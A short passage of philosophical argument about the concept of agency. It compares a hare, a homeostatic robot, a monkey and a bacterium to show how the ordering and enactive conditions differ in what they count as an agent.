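Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Sultan and DiFrisco both think that a hare's flight from a fox has physical causes and that natural selection shaped the hare's capacities. They could agree about every nerve cell involved and still differ over whether to call the hare an agent. Two engineers could agree about how the homeostatic robot works, who chose its set point and what happens when its battery runs flat. If one denies that the robot is an agent because it has nothing to lose, she is using "agent" more narrowly than her colleague.

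An ordering can, by definition, be based on values from any source, so both a monkey choosing juice and a robot choosing a corridor can meet an ordering condition. Under the enactive condition, at least in its strong version, the monkey qualifies as an agent and the robot does not. A bacterium also qualifies, though it may rank nothing, so anyone who uses the enactive condition as the whole test of agency does not need to require an ordering.
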